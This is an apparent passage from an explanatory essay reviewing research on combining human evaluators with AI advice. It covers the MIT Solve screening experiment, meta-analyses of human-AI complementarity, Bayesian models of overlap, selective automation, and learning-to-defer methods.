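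An average across judges would have hidden that minority. Banning all overrides would improve most judges' decisions but lose the contribution of the best judges. Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would be better still, but the court would first have to identify them, which requires many cases per judge and a way to handle the missing outcomes. The court couldn't identify them by how often they agree with the algorithm, because a judge who never overrides it can't improve on it.

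### The MIT Solve experiment

Hiring tests and risk scores give an evaluator a number or a colour. A language model can also give a paragraph of reasons and judge qualities that nobody has turned into data. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested both kinds of advice at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social entrepreneurs through annual competitions. More than 2,200 teams applied in 2024. Staff normally reject about half in a first screening, where two people read each application separately and meet only if they disagree.

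Screeners check five criteria. Three are objective: whether the proposal has reached the prototype stage, whether it addresses the competition's question, and whether it depends on technology. The staff regarded the other two as matters of opinion or gut instinct: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

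Lane and colleagues randomly picked 48 of the 531 proposals in a health equity competition and had GPT-4, a leading model at the time, judge each on all five criteria. They prompted the model to pass only proposals that clearly met the criterion. The model gave a probability for each criterion, and a proposal needed at least 75% on every one to pass. They call that threshold somewhat arbitrary, and chose it because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of its applications. The model recommended passing 20 proposals and failing 28, 11 on objective grounds and 17 on subjective ones.

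The 228 screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates) and 156 students and recent graduates. They made 3,002 decisions under three conditions: with no recommendation, with the AI's verdict on each criterion, or with those verdicts and a written rationale. Each person worked under two of the conditions, in random order, with a timer counting down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. Everyone could open an AI-written summary of the proposal, so some AI help was available even in the "human-only" condition.

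The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's.

| AI's recommendation | No recommendation | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |

On the objective criteria, the bare verdict raised agreement by 23 percentage points and the verdict with a rationale raised it by 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the subjective criteria, the bare verdict raised agreement by 20 points and the rationale added another 12, which was statistically significant. Experts shifted their decisions about as much as students on both kinds of rejection. Screeners also became stricter, passing 68% of proposals on their own, 62% with the bare verdict and 57% with the verdict and rationale.

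Screeners didn't necessarily agree more with each other when the AI's advice led them to agree more with the AI. Without a recommendation, they passed 76% of the proposals that the AI failed on subjective grounds. If those proposals were all alike, two randomly chosen screeners would agree about 64% of the time. With the AI's advice, the pass rate fell to 56% or 45%, and two screeners would agree only about 51% of the time, because the advice changed many decisions but not enough to create a new majority as large as the old one. Real proposals differ, so actual agreement would be higher in every condition and may have changed by a different amount. On the objective criteria, the same calculation shows agreement rising from 52% to about 70%.

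To test whether the decisions improved, Lane and colleagues asked MIT Solve's judges to rate the 48 proposals, six per judge. Better screening should widen the gap in ratings between the proposals that screeners pass and those they fail. The gap was 0.15 points for innovativeness and 0.21 for impact when screeners had no AI recommendation, 0.37 and 0.36 when they saw only a recommendation, and 0.31 and 0.29 when they also saw a rationale. The AI's advice therefore brought screeners closer to the judges, though a good rating from a judge doesn't prove that a health project will work.

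The gaps with and without a rationale are too similar to rank the two versions confidently. For feasibility, the order was reversed, at 0.44 with a rationale and 0.42 without. This may explain why accounts of the experiment differ. The 2024 version reported that screeners given the verdict alone chose better proposals than either other group. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that both forms of advice beat unaided screening and that rationales added nothing. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quoted a later version in which the verdict alone improved decisions and the verdict with a rationale did not. In none of these accounts did rationales make screeners more accurate than the verdict alone. The claim that rationales cancel the benefit of the advice is less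 certain, since the 2024 estimates show some benefit with them too.

The main reported result also changed, although the screeners, proposals and decisions are the same. In 2024 it was that AI advice made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. The 2025 conference abstract reports that they were 19% more likely to agree with the AI, while the working-paper abstract that Ethical Psychology (2025) reposted under the same title gives 19 percentage points. Percentage points fits the 2024 figures, in which agreement rose from 54% to 73% when screeners saw only the AI's verdict and to 75% when they also saw a rationale. A relative increase of 19% would have raised it only to 64%. The 9-point rise in rejections is smaller than the rise in agreement because it is a net effect of advice that led screeners to reject some proposals they would have passed and pass some they would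 have rejected.

### Reasoning, or the machine's impression?

A written rationale might improve on gut feel by making an evaluator check specific claims, but it might also just give the evaluator someone else's gut feel in well-organised prose. The difference matters most for the subjective criteria, where the rationale had its extra effect.

GPT-4 wrote its rationale before giving a probability, so the text could influence the score. But Lane and colleagues warn that such a rationale is a plausible story that fits the verdict, not a record of how the model reached it. This needn't matter much for a question such as whether a proposal has a prototype, because the screener can look for the prototype in the application. Whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time is harder to check. The model answered that question with an overall impression, shaped by one past proposal that passed, one that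 failed, and an instruction to be strict.

Screeners adopted the AI's reasons as well as its verdicts. When they rejected a proposal, they had to name the criterion it failed. Among proposals that the AI failed on subjective grounds, unaided screeners rejected about 11% for a subjective reason. That figure rose to roughly 34% when screeners saw only the AI's verdict and 43% when they also saw a rationale. Screeners' recorded reasons would therefore look more consistent with the AI in use, and an auditor might mistake that consistency for more careful thought.

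The screeners had little time for careful thought. A rationale of about 200 words takes most of a minute to read, yet screeners who received one took no longer to decide than those who didn't. They must have spent less time on something else, perhaps the application.

Mouse-click data give some support to the more hopeful view. When the AI had failed a proposal on objective criteria and supplied a rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners doubted the rationale and checked it. When the AI had failed a proposal on subjective criteria, clicking more was not linked to overriding. But the researchers did not assign anyone to click more, so screeners may have looked harder at proposals they already wanted to pass.

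Another possibility is that the rationale seemed weak on objective criteria only because the bare verdict had already brought agreement to 82%, leaving little room for it to rise. On subjective criteria, the bare verdict left agreement at 44%, so a persuasive paragraph could sway many more people.

The strongest evidence against showing a rationale comes from cases where the AI was wrong. In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, the co-author Charles Ayoubi describes proposals that the AI said to reject but that expert judges rated highly. Screeners overrode the AI 80% of the time when they saw only its verdict, and 40% of the time when they also saw a rationale. The drop suggests that they weren't using the rationale to reason. If they had been, it should have helped them most in these cases, because a weak argument for rejecting a good proposal gives a reader something to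 find fault with. In a different experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), narrative explanations similarly made people rely on AI predictions somewhat more without making their decisions substantially more accurate.

Persuasive text can also make a shared score harmful to smaller panels. In the panel example, suppose a rationale leads each evaluator to give the AI's score a weight of 70% instead of 50%. A lone evaluator's expected squared error falls only slightly, from 41 to 40.4. But the part of that error shared by all evaluators almost doubles, from 16 to 31.4, and the aid now harms panels of three or more.

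## Do a person and an AI together beat the better of the two?

The MIT Solve experiment compared screeners who saw an AI's advice with screeners who didn't. That comparison can show whether the advice helps, but finding out whether the screeners add anything to the AI also requires scoring the AI alone on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the experiments that had done this.

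### The 2024 meta-analysis

They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and followed the citations to and from each study that qualified. To qualify, a paper had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to work out how much participants varied. The search produced 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 results, or effect sizes, because many experiments tested several versions of an AI or measured several outcomes.

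Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g so that they could compare such different tasks. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that accuracy is 2.3 points lower.

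On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They did much better than people alone.

| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to +0.62 |
| The worse of the two | +1.14 | +0.90 to +1.38 |

These results are compatible because people are better at some tasks and the AI is better at others. Suppose people score 60% on one task and 80% on another, the AI scores 80% and 60%, and the two together score 75% on both. The combination averages 75%, while people and the AI each average 70% alone. But an organisation that used the AI for the first task and people for the second would score 80%. In the actual data, the AI outperformed people in 249 of the 370 results, so the combination could often improve on people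 and still fall short of the AI.

However, the person and AI together beat the better of the two in 140 of 315 results (44%) from decision tasks scored by accuracy, although some of those leads were probably due to chance. An organisation therefore can't tell from the average how its own evaluators and AI would do together.

### What changed the result

The table shows how the combination did against the better of the two in different kinds of experiment.

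| Kind of experiment | Results | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.65 |
| Answer is one of two options | 132 | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| Answer is one of several categories | 180 | +0.11 | −0.17 to +0.39 |
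| Answer is a number | 24 | −0.81 | −1.20 to −0.43 |

In a decision task, participants choose between options or give a number, as most evaluators do. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. The effect of combining a person with an AI differs between the two kinds of task by a statistically significant amount, but the gain on creation tasks could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation involves routine work that people can hand to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each produced a complete answer and the person then made the final choice.

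The losses were largest where the answer was a number or one of two options. Recruiters and grant reviewers mostly give answers of this kind, so the overall average may be too optimistic for them. But tasks with different kinds of answers also differed in other ways. On the numerical tasks, for example, the AI was usually much stronger than the people, which may explain the loss.

Combinations tended to gain when people were stronger than the AI and lose when the AI was stronger, and the difference was large. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show mathematically that complementarity depends on each side's ability to correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they found that a strong AI can discourage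 people from correcting its errors.

Two popular design features, explaining the AI's output and showing its confidence, made no significant difference. The average was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. It was −0.12 when participants saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they didn't.

### One loss and one gain

One study in the meta-analysis produced both a clear loss and a clear gain with the same design. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited about 25 online workers for each version of each task in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Each worker classified 30 items, either hotel reviews that might be fake or photographs of birds.

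| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird species | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was a mock-up whose mistakes the researchers controlled. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of the 10 items from two groups it handled badly. On each of those 10 items, the workers in the last column saw a warning about how often the AI got that type wrong.

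When the task was telling two kinds of woodpecker apart, workers who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse than workers who had no AI. Adding the warnings prevented that loss.

The warnings did not make workers more accurate on the flagged hotel reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think the workers didn't know what to do once they learned that the AI was probably wrong, although a review could only be genuine or fake. A worker who reversed the AI's answer on the 10 flagged reviews and accepted it on the other 20 would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. The workers did worse than the AI alone, even though they had enough information to beat it easily.

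The researchers also ran a third task, classifying satellite images, where people alone scored about 90% and the same AI made no significant difference. People who are more accurate than the AI therefore don't always gain from it. All three tasks were also unusual in that the researchers told workers the AI was 90% accurate overall, when it was 73% accurate on the items they saw.

### How far the result applies

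The experiments mostly predate the use of large language models as decision aids. Many participants were crowdworkers or students, who may lack a professional's knowledge and have less reason to be careful. The meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that people and AI can do together but neither can do alone.

Publication bias is unlikely to explain the loss relative to the better of the two, since gains are presumably easier to publish. Vaccaro and colleagues did find signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the improvement there may be inflated.

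More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person who had received the AI's input. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. In one, an AI classified the images where it predicted it would be more confident than a person and passed the rest to people. This selective automation scored 84%, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI. In another, physiotherapists corrected an AI's analysis of each patient and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI. In the third, people who edited AI-written summaries produced worse ones than people who wrote their own. The average across the three was +0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87. The loss in the meta-analysis is therefore mainly evidence about assistance and provides little evidence about selective automation.

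### Did participants have a chance to learn?

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The team went back to all 74 papers, and two researchers independently coded how each of the 370 results was produced. All the results came from laboratory or online settings, and the median participant judged 30 cases. Only ten papers included versions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along.

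Such feedback could help because a participant who learns the right answer after each case can discover which kinds of case the AI gets wrong. An explanation may help further by showing what the AI relied on when it made a mistake.

Berger and colleagues tested this with a Bayesian analysis that averages over many statistical models, including some that allow for publication bias. The table shows their estimates of Hedges' g, with 95% intervals, comparing a person and an AI together with the better of the two.

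| Experiments | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| Those where the AI explained its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |

Across all the experiments, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. The data were 2.4 times as likely under models in which feedback made a difference as under models in which it didn't. The ratio was 21 when the AI gave explanations, which is strong evidence of an effect, and 0.59 when it gave none, which is slight evidence against one. With feedback, the estimates have intervals that include zero whether or not the AI gave explanations, so the analysis doesn't establish that feedback produces complementarity. The firmest result is the loss when people received explanations without feedback.

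None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provided feedback may have chosen tasks on which people and the AI were more evenly matched, which would improve the results even without feedback. Only three of the ten papers tracked performance over time, so there is little direct evidence that participants were learning.

In the hotel-review task, accuracy among workers who saw the warnings rose by about 0.6 percentage points per item. If the rise was steady, their 69% average means they started at about 60% and finished at about 78%, above the AI's 73%. Cabrera and colleagues treat this trend as exploratory, but it shows how an average over 30 items could hide complementarity that appears only near the end.

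Even if feedback works, many evaluators, such as recruiters, get it late or not at all. Practising on old cases with known outcomes might help, although it would leave out applicants nobody hired.

### Newer evidence on generative AI

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the average performance of a person and an AI together, relative to the better of the two alone, rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in the first half of 2023. Evidence from newer systems doesn't support reading this rise as a sign that researchers were learning to combine people and AI more effectively.

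*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. It covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier one. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53, 95% interval +0.45 to +0.61) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced this loss to −0.20.

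The figure for the loss is based on much less evidence than the one for the gain. Only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI alone, and they contributed 171 results. The others can't show whether the person improved on the AI or made its results worse. Some of the loss may also be in speed rather than accuracy, because the analysis counts completion time as performance where a study measured it.

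When experiments divided the work between people and AI, the combination compared more favorably with the better of the two, which fits the small group of such experiments in 2024. But *AutoAnalysis* tested many features separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and treats these patterns as ideas for experiments. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but this may only be because explanations lead people to follow a stronger AI more often, which would not help them beat it.

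The automated method seems to have worked reasonably well. An AI model from a different developer rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to pursue and 83% of those about which papers to include, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. This was a small check, as were those by the method's creators. A more important limitation is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the AI systems in it are probably weaker than those an organisation could buy in late 2026. If a person and an AI together still typically do worse than the better of the two when the AI is the stronger one, newer systems could make complementarity harder to achieve.

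The evidence from medicine is thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies. In the two that used combined scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions, clinicians with a language model scored 4.9 percentage points higher than clinicians alone, but the likely effect in a new setting ranged from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using it did not consistently beat it.

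### Is beating both the right test?

Vaccaro and colleagues give a practical reason for the test. If a combination doesn't beat both of its members, an organisation could just use the better one. Campagner and colleagues likewise say the primary objective of human-AI interaction is to do better than either alone. Comparing assisted people only with unassisted people sets a lower standard, because almost any accurate AI can pass if people follow it often enough.

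Ferrario and colleagues object to making this test the gold standard. The test is purely relative, so a person who is right 40% of the time and an AI that is right 45% of the time would pass by reaching 50% together. An overall score can also hide harm to a smaller group. Suppose an AI makes 90 errors among 900 applicants from a majority group and 10 among 100 from a minority group. A person working with it makes 70 and 20 errors, respectively. The total falls from 100 errors to 90, but the minority's error rate doubles.

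The test also ignores the size and cost of the gain. Ferrario and colleagues propose measuring both. In their formula, L is the error of the person, the AI or the team, c is the cost of working together, and λ is the smallest reduction in error that the organisation would accept for each unit of cost:

net gain = min{L(human), L(AI)} − L(team) − λc

For example, suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, a person makes 60 and the two together make 40. The combination beats the AI, the better of the two, by 10 errors. If working together takes three extra minutes per case, the organisation spends 50 hours to avoid those 10 errors, or five hours per error. The combination is worthwhile only if the organisation is willing to spend at least that long to avoid an error.

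Ferrario and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical forensic examiner who uses a speaker-recognition tool to compare voices on recordings. The examiner and the tool are both accurate and usually agree, so working together improves the results only slightly. Each extra check takes scarce time, and the examiner must document it well enough to withstand cross-examination. Pursuing the last small gain in accuracy would delay hearings. The court cares more that the laboratory uses the tool only in conditions for which it has been validated, and that colleagues review the work.

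They propose asking instead whether a patient, manager or regulator has good reason to accept the team's output, which depends on whether the whole process is reliable. Evidence of reliability can include a record of outperforming both the person and the AI, as well as sound validation, trained staff, and monitoring when the AI or the cases change. Complementarity is not necessary, since nobody can improve on a perfect AI, and a person who simply defers to one may still be part of a reliable process. They therefore advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement.

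These objections are good reasons not to require complementarity, but the comparison with the AI alone is still necessary. Counting costs will often strengthen the case for automation, because the evaluator's time is usually one of the largest costs. And if the AI is perfect and the evaluator only defers to it, the organisation needs a reason other than accuracy to employ the evaluator.

Vaccaro and colleagues consider it appropriate to compare the human-AI team with people alone where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They also note that a person may be worth keeping to prevent a few very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. In these situations, comparing the team with the AI alone still shows how much accuracy the organisation gives up by keeping its evaluators.

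## What determines whether assisting or automating is more accurate?

Organisations cannot test every way of dividing work between their evaluators and an AI, but two recent theories can help predict which would be most accurate. One is based on how much information the AI has that the evaluator lacks, and the other on how often evaluators are right after seeing the AI's estimate. Under both theories, an ideal evaluator who weighed all the evidence correctly would never be less accurate with the AI's output than without it, or less accurate than the AI alone. Automation can therefore be more accurate than assistance only because real evaluators use the output badly.

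### New information and double counting

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of advice into two parts:

benefit of assistance = value of the AI's new information − loss from using the AI badly

The effect of AI assistance on accuracy depends on how much an ideal evaluator would gain by adding the AI's output to their own information, and how far the real evaluator falls short of that ideal. When the shortfall is larger than the gain, evaluators do worse with the AI than without it.

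An excellent AI may add almost no new information if it reads the same X-ray as an expert radiologist. But two weak sources can be much more informative together if they rely on separate evidence. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI that each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Taken by itself, a flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease, which is probably too low to justify treatment, while flags from both mean an 83% chance.

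Overlap is the share of the AI's information that the evaluator already has. If an AI uses ten equally useful facts about a grant application and the officer knows six of them, the overlap is 60%. Overlap becomes harmful through correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. For example, the same glowing reference might lead an officer to favour a project and also raise the AI's score. An officer who treats that score as a second opinion counts the reference twice and becomes more confident without new evidence.

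To find out when double counting outweighs the new information, Amin and colleagues model an evaluator who has to estimate a number. This evaluator knows how accurate each source is and makes only one mistake, which is to ignore the overlap. The model measures information as precision, or one divided by the variance of a source's errors. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case, h the precision of the evaluator's own information, a the precision of the AI's, and λ the overlap. The expected squared errors are then:

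evaluator alone: 1/(p + h)

AI alone: 1/(p + a)

evaluator with AI: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

In the last line, 1/T is the error the evaluator would make if the two sources really were independent, and the other term is the error added by the overlap. The table shows the errors when the overlap is 60% and p and h both equal 1.

| AI's precision | Evaluator alone | AI alone | Evaluator with AI | Ideal evaluator with AI |
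|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The new information from the weakest AI would add about 0.008, but double counting takes away slightly more, so the evaluator does better without it. The middle AI is less accurate than the evaluator, but the two together are more accurate than either alone. The strongest AI also helps the evaluator, but it is more accurate alone than the evaluator is with its help. Even an ideal evaluator would improve on it by only 0.003.

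With a different overlap, the pattern changes. Below 50%, most of the AI's information is new, so even a weak AI helps. Above 50%, the AI helps only if its precision exceeds

(p + h)(2λ − 1).

The AI alone does better than the assisted evaluator once its precision exceeds

[h − 2λp + √((h − 2λp)² + 8λh(p + h))] / 4λ.

If the overlap exceeds ½ + h/(2(p + h)), assistance is never the best choice, because the AI becomes good enough to replace the evaluator before it becomes good enough to help. That limit is 75% when p and h are equal. The next table again uses p = h = 1 and shows which arrangement is best as the AI's precision increases.

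| Overlap | Evaluator alone is best | Evaluator with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | never | below 3.11 | above 3.11 |
| 40% | never | below 1.71 | above 1.71 |
| 60% | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | above 1.21 |
| 80% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

The same AI could therefore help one profession and harm another. A doctor who examines a patient learns things that aren't in the records, while a grant officer who reads the same file as the AI mostly learns nothing extra. But Amin and colleagues leave measuring this overlap in real workplaces to future research, so an organisation can't yet tell which row of the table applies to it. Correlation neglect, or counting shared evidence twice, is also only one way to use advice badly, and the thresholds would be different for an evaluator who distrusts the AI.

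### A rule for each case

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measure how often people are right after seeing the AI's estimate, so they don't need to model evaluators' mistakes. The estimate is a probability, x, that the answer is "yes". It has to be calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the cases rated 70% are "yes". V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x decides correctly.

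An AI deciding alone would answer "yes" if x were above 0.5 and be right with probability x. Otherwise it would answer "no" and be right with probability 1 − x. Its chance of being right is therefore the larger of the two, max(x, 1 − x). To get the most correct answers, an organisation should automate a case when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise leave it to a person.

At x = 0.5, the AI can only guess, so it is right half the time. Agarwal and colleagues found that people were right 62% of the time on such cases, so V(0.5) = 0.62 and a person should decide. In 1,000 such cases, people would make 120 fewer errors than the AI. At x = 0.9, the AI is right 90% of the time. To beat that, people would have to reject its answer mostly in the 10% of cases where it is wrong. People did not beat the AI at any value of x above 0.69. At x = 0.81, for example, they were right about 79% of the time.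 The rule therefore automates the case at x = 0.9.

Anyone who followed the AI would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). A V(x) below this is a sign of under-response, or giving the AI's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. In this experiment, people under-responded mainly because they overrated their own information.

In a July 2024 fact-checking experiment, 1,501 adults in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of winning another $20. For each statement, they saw the probability that it was true according to GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The model had no internet access, but participants could search the web. Participants were less accurate than the AI alone when this probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and more accurate in between.

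Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict the accuracy of several policies. In September they tested the policies on 2,000 new participants.

| Policy | First-stage figure | Second-stage result |
|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest with the AI's estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases; people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case with the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
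| People decide every case without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

People achieved 73.5% in the first stage, and the other first-stage figures are predictions. Following the AI on every statement would give 73.3%.

In the second stage, selective automation with advice was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation and 2.6 points more accurate than advice on every case, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Giving people the AI's estimate for the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. An estimate near 50% gives a person very little information. The gain came almost entirely from assigning each case to the person or the AI, whichever was better at it. Selective automation with advice also took an average of 20 seconds of human time per statement, compared with 45 when people judged every statement with advice.

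To test whether a more sophisticated way of combining the two could do much better, Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical formula that used both the AI's probability and the one each participant had reported. It reached 75.3%, hardly more than selective automation.

The predictions were less accurate for people working without AI, who did 1.6 points better than predicted. The statements on which the AI was confident were also a little easier for people, but the method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, regardless of which statements it describes.

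This assumption would fail badly if the person and the AI had exactly the same information. When the AI's estimate was 50%, the person would be equally uncertain and would be right half the time. But if a designer showed "50%" for a mixture of cases, half of which the AI was sure were true and half of which it was sure were false, the person would also be sure about each case and would always be right. In the experiment, people's unaided estimates were only weakly correlated with the AI's, at 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones, so the assumption did little harm. The assumption would be riskier for a panel of officers who read the same files as the AI.

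An organisation can estimate V(x) from its past decisions if its evaluators saw the AI's estimates and it knows the right answers. In lending and bail, many outcomes are missing, so estimating V(x) would again require an experiment or further assumptions.

### Training a system to choose who decides

V(x) is the same for all cases with the same AI probability. But an officer trained in engineering may be much better at judging an engineering application than one from another field, even if the AI gives both a probability of 50%. A method called learning to defer uses everything on record about a case to choose whether the AI or a person should decide it.

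Rejection learning, an older form of selective automation, hands cases to a person based only on the AI's confidence. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* that this ignores how good that person is at judging them. They give the example of an AI that detects skin cancer but is poor at recognising a type without pigment. Rejection learning would pass those cases to a doctor, but the AI should keep them if the doctor is even worse at recognising that type. If the doctor is excellent at recognising some other illness, the AI should pass on those cases even when it is fairly confident. The same reasoning applies to fairness, so the system should send fewer cases from a group to someone who is biased against it.

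Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this into a precise rule. The system should defer when

P(person is right | case) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right | case).

For example, if the AI has a 60% chance of being right and the doctor has a 55% chance, the AI decides. If the AI's chance is 85% and the doctor's is 95%, the doctor decides.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of possible answers. The model divides a total probability of 1 among the answers, including "defer", and training reduces this quantity:

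loss = −log q(correct answer) − E · log q(defer)

Here q is the probability that the model gives an answer, and E is 1 if the expert judged that training case correctly and 0 if not. The model can reduce its loss by giving the correct answer or, only where the expert was right, by deferring. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a sufficiently flexible model that minimises the expected loss will follow the rule above.

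The AI that is most accurate alone is not always the best one for sharing work with a human. Training the AI for accuracy first and deciding afterwards which cases to pass on can fail when it has limited data or capacity. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases, with an expert who is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained to handle both groups may do badly on both. If the model is trained together with the rule for who decides each case, the expert can take the larger group and the model can specialize in the smaller one.

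Learning to defer needs examples of the expert's decisions alongside the correct answers, and it usually treats the expert's accuracy as fixed, although real people's accuracy varies. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.74% of scans without cancer in the early morning but only 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues propose a system that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers less when performance drops. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer, but only in tests with simulated experts. Madras and colleagues also tested their method on simulated decision makers, so only trials with working evaluators, such as those in medicine, can show how large the benefit is in practice.

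Automating some cases can also change how accurately people judge the rest. Agarwal and colleagues consider a policy that automatically accepts statements with more than a 58% chance of being true and sends the rest to people. A method that treats people's accuracy as fixed predicts that they will get 61.2% of the remaining statements right. Agarwal and colleagues predict 65.3%, because people who know that the statements most likely to be true have been removed will be more sceptical of the others. Reviewers' time is also limited. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the burden of deferring a case to a person as dependent on the state of the review system, so a case worth deferring on a quiet day may not be worth deferring when the queue is long.

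### Why confidence isn't enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any fixed rule for turning the evaluator's and the AI's probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes be less accurate than the worse of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. This holds even if both are perfectly calibrated. It applies to simple rules that an organisation might try when it has no examples of both parties' decisions, such as following whichever is more confident or averaging their probabilities.

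An example with 100 cases shows how this can happen.

| Cases | Human's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Answer really is yes | Human right | AI right | More confident party right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | | | 60 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

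Suppose a human and an AI judge the same 100 cases and both are calibrated. Each gives 50 cases an 80% probability of "yes", of which 40 are "yes", and the other 50 a 40% probability, of which 20 are "yes". If each answers "yes" whenever its probability is above 50%, each is right 70 times. But if the more confident one is wrong every time they disagree, following it gives only 60 correct answers. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60% in every disagreement, which is still a "yes", so it produces the same errors.

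A probability that is reliable across all of someone's cases may be unreliable in the cases where the other party disagrees. An organisation that had tested both parties on these 100 cases would notice that the answer is always "no" when they disagree, and could use that pattern to get 80 answers right. Under the theorem, people and AI can still do better together, but calibration alone doesn't guarantee it. An organisation also needs data on how the two perform on the same cases, or good reason to think that their judgements are independent. Learning to defer and V(x) both use such data.

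The one exception to the theorem is that following a calibrated party is always safe when it gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious errors, much as Meehl would let a clinician override a formula because of a broken leg. But people who feel certain are often wrong. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment, 16% of the statements that participants rated definitely true were false, and 29% of those they rated definitely false were true.

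### Does better AI make automation win?

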